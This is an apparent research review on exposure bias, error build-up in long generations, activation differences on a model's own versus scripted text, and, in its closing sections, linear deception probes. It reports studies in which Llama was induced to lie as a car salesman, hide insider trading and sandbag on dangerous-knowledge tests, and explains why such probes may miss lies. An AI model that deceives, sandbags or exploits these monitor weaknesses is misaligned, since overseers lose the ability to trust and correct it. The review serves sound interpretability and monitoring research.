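By 2016 several groups of language researchers had blamed teacher forcing for text that got worse as it went on, and many proposed other ways to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), tested whether this problem, known as exposure bias, was large enough to need fixing. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either real text or the model itself. The model then wrote the next 20. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written clearly better text after real prefixes than after its own, and the gap should have grown with prefix length.

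It was barely better, with automatic scores for quality and diversity differing by about 1% or less at every prefix length. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters put the gap at 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 for fit with the context, and again it did not clearly grow with prefix length.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on text generated by a large one, so that the correct next-word probabilities were known. The small model's probabilities were 0.1% to 2.7% further from the large model's after prefixes it had written itself than after prefixes from the large model's text. When the words in the large model's prefixes were shuffled, the small model's probabilities were almost 90% further off, so the test could detect damage. The small model also recovered from shuffled prefixes as it kept generating. One likely reason for the small effect of its own prefixes is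 that a model mostly writes prefixes that were common in its training data, which are the ones it has learned to continue best.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned whether exposure bias was a separate problem. The probability of a text can be split into one factor per word, each conditioned on the true earlier words, so maximising that probability means training the model to predict each word from the true earlier words. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would generate perfectly, even if it had never trained on its own output. On this view, "exposure bias" is a failure to generalise to new prefixes, judged by some standard other than the probability of the test text.

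Arora and colleagues found evidence that errors accumulate. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens, and summed its error in log-probability. They measured this error against a copy of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia, which they used in place of the true distribution of text. The total error grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate they described as near-quadratic. It was higher than if errors had merely added up, by 61% for greedy decoding, 70% for beam search (which looks for the most probable whole text), 39% for ordinary sampling and 25% for sampling at a temperature of 1.2. Greedy decoding often got stuck repeating one sentence.

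These figures are well below the worst case, in which the total error over hundreds of tokens would be hundreds of times higher. But every run used the same weights and had the same teacher-forced error, so the choice of decoding method alone moved the excess from 25% to 70%. Perplexity, the standard teacher-forced score, correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step (0.9997) but much less well with the error in generated text (0.40).

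| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Prefixes of 20–60 tokens, with checks at 80 and 100 | Texts of up to 512 tokens |
| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | GPT-2, without tuning on Wikipedia |
| Decoding | Mostly ordinary sampling | Greedy, beam search and several kinds of sampling |
| Measure | Quality of the next 20 tokens; distance between next-word probabilities | Total log-probability error since the start |
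| Result | About 1–3% loss, no growth | 25–70% excess, growing with length |

Length explains part of the disagreement. If the error per token rose steadily by 80% over 500 tokens, the total excess would be 40%, about what Arora and colleagues found for ordinary sampling, but the rise by token 60 would be less than 10%. He and colleagues found an even smaller effect, probably in part because of their measure. Log-probability error, unlike the distances they used, has no maximum, so a few prefixes after which GPT-2 gives the expected word almost no probability can dominate the total. The tuned copy may also be poor at predicting what should follow a looping text. The findings are compatible if errors build up little in short sampled passages and more in long ones, especially when decoding favours the most likely token. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is in current models.

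Remedies change what the model sees in training. Scheduled sampling (2015) randomly replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) instead feed in a random mixture of the correct token's vector and an average of the vectors for the tokens to which the model gave high probability. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on school mathematics problems gave 44.7% accuracy with teacher forcing, 46.4% with scheduled sampling and 49.3% with the mixture. Across seven models, the mixture gained 2.1 to 4.1 points.

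The model's predictions in that blend all start from correct prefixes. When Fahes and colleagues fed predictions back through the model several times, which is closer to free generation, results got worse beyond a small number of passes. This fits Schmidt's view that such methods help a model generalise better than it fits the idea that a model needs training on long chains of its own mistakes.

### When teacher forcing fails to teach a plan

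A model can also fail in generation without any build-up of errors. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal node at the end of one path. The model must write out the nodes from the centre to the goal.

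Only the first node after the centre is hard to predict, because choosing it requires tracing the path back from the goal. Each later node can be found by following a connection from the node before. During teacher-forced training, the correct first node is already in the prefix when the model predicts the rest, so the model learns to look up connections. It then learns nothing more from the later nodes, and the first node alone gives too little guidance for learning to trace a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

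Models trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path about as often as chance. Given the first node of a randomly chosen path, they almost always followed that path to its end. With five paths of four nodes each, such a model would get 20% of first nodes and nearly all the others right, so its per-node accuracy under teacher forcing would be about 80%. It would reach the goal 20% of the time when generating freely.

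The order of the training text affects whether models learn this task. Models trained to write the path backwards, from goal to centre, learned it. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the normal order and ordinary teacher forcing, but in some training examples they inserted a few later nodes before the first one as a preview. With 20 paths, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote no preview at test time. With two paths of twice the length, accuracy stayed near 50% without a preview and reached 91% when the model wrote one first. Teacher forcing can therefore teach this plan if the informative tokens come early enough in the training data. The claim that the failure extends to more complex planning is a conjecture, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out.

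### The constant-error model

A popular way to forecast performance on long tasks treats every step as an independent trial with the same accuracy $p$, where a single mistake means failure. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the horizon, the length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

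At $s=0.5$, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon is about $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish, even though the gain looks trivial on a short test.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and go on to show that its assumptions fail. Accuracy can change along the way. If each step has one right answer, the exact version is

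$$P(\text{no mistake in }T\text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the accuracy at step $t$ given that every earlier step was right. Teacher forcing on a correct text measures exactly these accuracies. It can therefore forecast when the first mistake will come, as long as the researcher measures late steps as well as early ones.

A test on correct histories can't show how often a model will err after its first mistake. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its history is correct and on 10% once it has made a mistake. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%. But it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 1.0 at the constant rate.

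Self-correction lengthens the horizon. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them before they matter, its effective error rate is 0.1% and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69.

### Self-conditioning and the corrected-history control

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

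The experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the product formula, its average accuracy on error-free histories over those turns was below about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the smaller ones already handled a single step easily.

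Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues graded each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Setting the share to zero gives a corrected-history control, in which any remaining decline comes from length.

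Both causes mattered. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value but improved with model size. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect. As the share of injected errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 kept falling, even in these three models. A test using only correct histories would have missed this decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation, which is another mistake when the history is full of mistakes.

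The control is unusually clean because each reply is just a number in fixed tags, so a corrected history is token for token what the model would have written had it made no mistakes. The injected errors are less natural, since the model's own errors may be smaller or cluster on harder sums. The experiment shows that wrong totals in the context cause further errors, but the size of the effect in normal use depends on the errors the model makes.

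The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for getting tasks right, may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the history may also help. When Sinha and colleagues read the new reasoning, they found it did not refer to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, but that test is harder to run well because changing an answer without changing the reasoning above it creates a history that contradicts itself.

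Other fixes worked less well or less generally. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this suits tasks like a running total, where the last value contains everything the model needs to continue. Prompts to recheck earlier work helped Gemma models at first, but the rechecking then filled up their context. The same prompts did almost nothing for Qwen3's thinking models.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less rigorous. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures of AI agents and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They did not compare these failures with runs in which the history had been corrected, and an agent may repeat an action simply because it can't come up with a better one. The same project also ranked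 2025 models by how many additions they could do in one turn. GPT-5 came first with 2,176, but the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### Which part of the task fails

A drop in accuracy can reflect several problems. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scores three parts of a 400-step task separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, receives a record containing a short code and two numbers. It writes how many records it has seen so far, repeats the code and adds the numbers, or reports a duplicate if the code has appeared before. The model's own answers stay in its context, so it generates freely throughout. Serval ran 20 episodes on each of two computers.

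On the first computer, the chance per step of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying and adding stayed roughly level, though the data don't rule out that it doubled.

The rise in duplicate errors included both missed repeats and false alarms. Late in the task, the model was no worse than it had been early on at recognizing codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps. But only the later part contained codes from 150 or 300 steps back, and the model missed 28 of those 160. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although eight errors are weak evidence.

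The counter was reliable only while nothing disturbed it. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made it fail in all 20 episodes on both computers, but affected copying and adding much less, if at all. In another test, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's own past answers by 10, at about step 100. In all 20 episodes, the model carried the wrong value forward and never corrected it.

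The number of errors depends on the scoring method. Sinha and colleagues grade each update, so a counter that is 10 too high but still goes up by one each time would count as a single mistake. Serval compares the counter with its true value, so every later line is also wrong, which is the worst case behind the quadratic bound.

When each new message began with the true count, Serval returned to it in all 20 altered episodes, typically after one step. Without this reminder, the irrelevant text caused counter errors in 15 of 20 episodes of 200 steps. The reminder prevented all such errors, while neutral filler of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It led to a recovery of at least five steps in 8 of 15 episodes, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. The reminders came from the test program, which always knew the true count. An agent in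 use would need another source it can trust, such as a log kept by ordinary software.

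## Checking whether activations differ on the model's own text

Mistakes that build up over a long generation change the text a model reads, so they should change its activations too. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) looked for this change in recurrent networks, an older design that carries everything it has read in one vector, the hidden state. They trained one on recordings of monks chanting, then compared its hidden states when it read real audio with its hidden states when it read audio it had generated. By step 500, the two sets were clearly separate on a two-dimensional map.

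Professor Forcing is a training method meant to remove this difference. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of hidden state, while the main network learns to predict the real data and to produce hidden states that the discriminator can't tell apart. On the chanting, the distance between the centres of the two regions fell by 40%, though this figure is rough because it comes from t-SNE maps, which distort distances. Listeners rated the new samples 2.20 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.30 for samples from ordinary teacher forcing.

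Lamb and colleagues found that the method made no difference when they trained on speech sequences of fewer than 100 steps or on text predicted word by word. It helped slightly on text predicted letter by letter, where the same passage takes many more steps. The gap between the two modes may therefore develop only over long sequences, which fits He and colleagues' finding that short prefixes written by the model do little harm.

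### Five models read each other's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a similar difference in chat models, starting from how certain the models are about the next token. The measure is output entropy:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1. The toy distribution from the first section, with "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33, has an entropy of 1.21 nats, about the same as that of a choice between 3.4 equally likely words.

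Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Those texts differ in subject and format as well as author, so Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a more controlled comparison. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" The researchers then ran each model on all five sets of answers under teacher forcing, with the answers placed in the assistant's turn.

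All five models had their lowest average entropy on their own answers. If Llama's answers were the easiest to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on them. The pattern also held when all five played pirates and when they all played scientists.

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared one model's certainty across several texts, and there is no mathematical guarantee that a model will be most certain on its own text. Text sampled from a model is on average less surprising to that model than to any other, but that fact is about different models reading the same text.

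Llama's base version, which has had no chat training, showed about the same entropy on all five sets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the chat version had written the "own" answers. OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, allows a better test because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Here each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five chat models:

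| Checkpoint | What the latest stage trains on | Entropy on own text, compared with others' |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary documents | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Lower everywhere |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

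The effect appeared before the reinforcement learning stage, so a model can acquire it without training on its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that chat training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this confidence then leads to more confidence.

The effect also varied with model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. However, the small models' answers were compared with those from the five much larger models. If large models write more predictable text, that could have hidden an effect in the small ones.

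### How a surprising token raises entropy

The surprise of a token is $S=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. In the toy example, "all" has a surprise of 0.82 nats and "that" has 2.53. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals the entropy of its predictions by definition. Text from other sources often has an average surprise higher than the entropy.

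To see what one surprising token does, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, appended a single token and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens from 20 different ranks, from the most probable to quite unlikely ones. The change was roughly linear:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the chat model on chat prompts, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative on chat prompts. To illustrate with invented values, if $a=0.5$, $\beta=-0.3$ and entropy starts at 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 2 nats raises entropy to 1.2 nats, while a token exactly as surprising as expected lowers it to 0.7. On web text, with $\beta=0$, the first token would raise entropy to 1.5 nats and the second would leave it at 1.0.

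The negative intercept may be partly due to where the measurements were taken, as well as to chat formatting. All the chat measurements came from the start of an answer, where the first word or two may determine much of what follows, but the web measurements did not.

This shows that surprising tokens raise entropy, but not how the model does this. To find out whether it uses an internal record of surprise, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted Llama's activations into bins by how surprising the token just read was, then averaged each bin. The averages, called centroids, formed a curve ordered from low surprise to high. The researchers then steered the model by moving its activations in the first 40 of its 80 layers towards a chosen centroid. Steering towards low-surprise centroids lowered output entropy, and steering towards high-surprise ones raised it. The record of surprise is therefore at least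 part of the cause, although how it changes the prediction is unknown.

A model's own text contains few unexpected tokens, so its internal surprise signal stays low and its next prediction is more certain. This can happen without the model ever identifying an author, so the term Asvin G. and Lindsey use for it, "implicit recognition", is somewhat overstated. Whether or not it counts as recognition, it is a problem for anyone measuring activations, because a scripted prefix can put the model in a state of higher surprise than it would reach when generating freely.

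### A topic chosen before the first token

Chat models also seem to choose a topic before they start writing. When asked 50 times to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", a base model names many foods, while the chat model mostly repeats a few. Asvin G. and Lindsey found the same contrast in all eight subjects they tried, including sports, philosophers and inventions.

They then disrupted the model's plan by asking it to describe haggis, taking the opening of its answer ("Haggis is") and using that as a prefill under the open question about any food. For the next few hundred tokens, the chat model's entropy was higher than when the same opening followed the haggis question, and this held in every subject. The prefill had the reverse effect in the base model, presumably because it narrowed an open question.

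The model had written those opening words itself, but in another context. So reusing a model's own sentences doesn't guarantee a natural state. This agrees with the weak effects Macar and colleagues found for transplanted sentences.

Concentrated answers alone do not prove that the model chooses before the first token, because a model that chooses as it writes could also strongly favor one answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey found stronger evidence in a later experiment, in which they altered what the model had stored while reading the question.

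### Centroids that point in different directions

A shift in entropy would matter little for most interpretability work if activations encoded everything else in the same way. Asvin G. and Lindsey used centroids to check whether activations encode entropy and surprise themselves in the same way across different kinds of text. They built sets of centroids for eight quantities, such as the surprise of the latest token, the entropy of the next prediction and running averages of both. After subtracting the overall mean from each set, they measured the cosine of the angle between centroids for the same value in different kinds of text. A cosine of 1 means the centroids point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

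When the base and chat versions of Llama both read web text, the cosines between their directions at layer 21 were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities, so chat training had left most of these directions recognisable. When the base model read web text and the chat model read its own answers, every cosine was negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the average cosine as near zero across all 80 layers. They also give two different accounts of how well the curves kept their shape, but in both accounts the directions no longer matched.

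That comparison changes the model, the format and the text's author all at once. A control changed only the assistant's turns, which were either Llama's own or replacements from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The same chat model read both versions in the same format. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that the two sets of centroids were still nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but they give no figures.

For a probe this could be serious. If some property shifts activations by an amount $\delta$ along a direction $u_{\text{script}}$ in scripted text, and by the same amount along $u_{\text{own}}$ in the model's own text, a probe that reads $u_{\text{script}}$ registers a shift of

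$$\delta\,(u_{\text{script}}\cdot u_{\text{own}})=\delta\cos\theta$$

At a cosine of 0.05, only 5% of the signal remains. At −0.38, the probe would read the property backwards, and faintly.

### How far the rotation generalises

The control doesn't rule out other explanations, because it changed the quality of the answers as well as their author. A model with 3 billion parameters writes worse answers than one with 70 billion. Answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model would have been a fairer replacement, and Asvin G. and Lindsey already had some.

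The kinds of token in each bin may also have changed. Llama gives most of its own tokens a probability near 1, so the ones with high surprise are probably unusual, perhaps the first word of a new point or a rare name. In the replacement text, ordinary words could have the same level of surprise because the style differs slightly from Llama's. Averages over different kinds of token can point in different directions even if the model encodes surprise the same way in both sets. Comparing the same words in both sets would test this.

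The model may not use these directions. Moving activations along the centroids for the entropy of the next prediction, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. If the direction controlled entropy, the change should have been close to 0.93. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that many of the representations they found are readable but not causal, with surprise as the exception. This makes the rotation weaker evidence that the model computes differently on its own text. The rotation still matters for probes, which rely only on a correlation and will fail if it shifts.

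Most importantly, none of this evidence concerns truth or deception. Entropy and surprise depend directly on how predictable a text is, so they are the most likely to differ between the model's own text and other text. There is less reason to expect a direction that separates true statements from false ones to change.

The closest evidence on that point comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which tracks directions for factuality through scripted conversations. These directions could flip as the model took on a role. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the directions flipped back and forth with the side being argued. The researchers repeated one conversation on-policy, keeping the user's messages nearly the same and letting the model write its own replies, and saw similar flipping.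 In that case, the role seems to have mattered more than who wrote the words. But one conversation is not enough to settle the question, and nobody has yet run the centroid comparison for deception with only the author of the text changed.

### Why explicit reports use another mechanism

A model can also say outright that someone has prefilled its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether this depends on the same surprise signal. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening of its answer, had it answer a question, and then asked it whether the opening had been prefilled.

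After the model finished its answer, the researchers replaced the vectors stored in the KV cache for the user's question with those from the paired question. For example, an answer that began with a prefill about haggis now followed the stored vectors for "Describe haggis" instead of "Think of a food". In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model had given the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had answered the open question without a prefill, the same swap made it falsely report a prefill in each of the eight subjects at one or more timings.

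The swap took place after the model had read every token of the answer, when the surprise of each token was already fixed. So the verdict must depend on the model later comparing the stored question with the finished answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part in the entropy and surprise directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect.

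They interpret the stored vectors as the model's intention. The swap can't establish that, because it replaces the question along with any plan the model formed while reading it. A model with no plan might still detect that an essay on pizza doesn't fit a question about haggis.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's activations instead of the question. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced an unrelated word as the reply. When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for that word while the model was reading the original sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had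 no similar effect, and neither did adding the pattern for a random other word. This is better evidence that the model's answer depends on something like an earlier intention.

The separation between implicit and explicit recognition is less clear in other tasks. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a follow-up to the work with Lindsey, G. (2026) asked the same Llama model whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. Without steering, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Steering strongly along a direction linked to entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and steering the opposite way lowered them to about 0.05. Most of this effect came from steering on the text before the summary. Steering only on the summary made the model deny writing any of the summaries.

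Entropy can't be the whole basis for these authorship claims either. Llama has very low entropy on famous passages it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet correctly classifies them as text it didn't write. The safest conclusion is that judgements about prefilling don't use the surprise signal in the setting Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, while other judgements of authorship use it along with much other information. A prefill may still change a model's activations considerably when the model fails to report it.

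### Directions for self-recognition

Asvin G. and Lindsey infer from entropy that a model recognizes its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, 2024) looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a person, and subtracted the model's average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own.

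Adding the resulting vector around layer 16 could make the model claim to have written nearly any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny it. Removing the vector from the activations cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The vector also worked when Ackerman and Panickssery added it only to the text being judged, not to the answer, so it affected how the model read the text as well as what it said. The model's judgements barely correlated with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

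It is less clear that the vector represents "I wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, the style that chat training rewards. The model had also been using length as a clue, and it struggled to tell its own writing from that of other chat models once all the texts had the same length. When it judged single texts written by either itself or people, its accuracy was only 52% to 66%.

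Later models aren't reliably better at recognizing their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models did worse than a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and were close to chance at picking the author from ten models.

The vector is most useful as a warning to researchers with scripted datasets. If the model wrote the honest examples and a human wrote the deceptive ones, a probe could learn the vector's direction and only seem to detect deception. Researchers can check for this with Ackerman and Panickssery's method by removing the direction and seeing whether the probe still works.

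### Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's own text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each activation into a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers then try to interpret the features individually. The text used to train an SAE often differs from the text it is later used to analyse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for instance, trained an SAE on a base model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with chat versions of that model.

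In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the model itself had generated from only the token that opens a document. They trained each SAE twice with different random starting points and counted the features that appeared both times. For Pythia 2.8B, a small base model, 29% of features recurred when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for instruction data and 23% for text from a smaller Pythia model. The choice of training text made much less difference for that smaller model.

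Web text gave even more repeatable features than self-generated text in nine of ten comparisons, probably because it is more varied. In five of seven models, though, self-generated text produced fewer features that fire often on random strings of tokens. Its features also usually worked better as inputs to simple classifiers.

These results don't show that an SAE for a chat model should train only on that model's output. Cho and colleagues tested base models, not chat or reasoning models, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found no difference in base models between the model's own text and text from other sources. Variety in the training text seems to matter at least as much as whether the model wrote it, so a mixture of web text and real conversations may be better.

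### Checks before trusting a scripted dataset

The easiest check needs no labels. A researcher can replay both the model's own transcripts and the scripts, and compute the average of $S-H$ over the assistant's tokens in each. If the model sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens ruled out, the average on its own text should be close to zero. A clear departure from zero suggests a faulty replay or the wrong settings. If the average is much higher on the scripts, they keep the model in a high-surprise state that it would seldom reach in use.

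Plotting this by position helps. When G. gave Llama text written in character as a pirate or a detective, but with an ordinary assistant prompt, the first 20 tokens were two to three times as surprising as with the matching prompt. The ratio had shrunk by token 80, so measurements taken late in a script may be more reliable than those taken near its start.

Next, the researcher can train a classifier to distinguish activations on scripted text from activations on the model's own text, much like the discriminator in Professor Forcing. Prompts used for training should not appear in the test set. The classifier will often succeed, but that alone is no reason to discard the scripts, because it may be detecting a harmless difference in punctuation. The researcher should remove the direction the classifier uses from the activations and repeat the original measurement. If the result changes, the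 difference between the scripts and the model's own text was affecting it.

A more direct test estimates the direction of interest twice, once from scripts and once from the model's own text, and compares the two. Noise alone can make them look unrelated, especially with few examples, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. Splitting each dataset in half gives a correction:

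$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}\approx\frac{\cos(\text{script half},\text{own half})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{script halves})\times\cos(\text{own halves})}}$$

If the directions from scripted and own-text halves have a cosine of 0.30, the two scripted halves have a cosine of 0.72, and the two own-text halves have a cosine of 0.50, then the corrected cosine is 0.30/√(0.72 × 0.50), or 0.50. In this example the directions differ, but much less than the raw cosine suggests. If the cosine between the two halves of either dataset is very low, the test is not yet informative.

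If the directions differ, having another model of similar ability rewrite the script with the same content may show why. The researcher should also check the raw requests for stray formatting. Wang and colleagues found that removing hidden tags changed how often models denied writing a transcript. They also found that a writer model's text was harder to detect when the writer had seen examples of the target model's style.

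SAE features need two further checks. The SAE should reconstruct activations on the model's own conversations about as well as on the SAE's training text, and the features behind a claim should reappear in a second training run. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that features will reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) found that reconstruction often came close to its best on far less data than repeatable features required. In one Gemma model, only 2% of features matched those of a reference SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million.

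For rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, there may be too few on-policy examples to estimate a direction. A researcher can still compare the scripted and on-policy directions for a related property that the model shows often, such as stating something false by mistake. A large rotation between the two would be a good reason to distrust the scripts, but a small one would be only mild reassurance about deception.

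## Testing probes trained on scripted responses

A deception probe takes a model's activations and estimates whether the model is lying. Researchers mostly train these probes on lies the model did not choose to tell, because deliberate lies are rare and hard to collect. The probes then have to work on lies the model writes itself. The rotated entropy directions that Asvin G. and Lindsey found give reason to doubt that they will, but direct tests on deceptive text have had more mixed results.

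### How a deception probe works

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested them on Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later rebuilt one at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe the recipe:

1. Pair statements from a collection of true and false facts with system prompts that call for honesty or deception.
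2. Run the model on each statement without its last five words, and record the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the "honest" activations from the "deceptive" ones.
4. To judge a new response, average the classifier's output over the response's tokens, leaving out any hidden reasoning.
5. Flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

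With weights $w$ and offset $b$ from step 3, the score of a response with $n$ tokens is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

The researcher scores ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception and sets the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest responses that the probe flags, is therefore 1% on ordinary chat. Recall is the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags.

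AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a probe's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three honest answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

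A probe with a high AUROC can still raise far too many false alarms when used as a monitor. Suppose a model lies strategically in one response out of 10,000, and a probe has 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate. In a million responses, the probe catches 95 of the 100 lies but also flags 9,999 honest responses, so only about one in 106 flagged responses is a lie.

Researchers also use scripts because natural lies are so rare. At the same rate, collecting 500 of them for training would take about five million responses, and someone would have to find the lies among them. A developer who had 500 examples of a model plotting against its users would probably have stopped using that model. Researchers therefore write the lies themselves, instruct or pressure a model to lie, or train a "model organism", a model they deliberately teach the bad behaviour.

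### Apollo's results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried two training sets for their probes, one with contrasting instructions like those above and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, which played a dishonest car salesman, hid insider trading, or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They report that the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat.

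They still considered this too weak for a robust defence, and noticed that the probe sometimes flagged text about deception when the model had no deceptive intent. A false positive rate measured on unrelated chat would understate that problem, since few of those answers mention deception.

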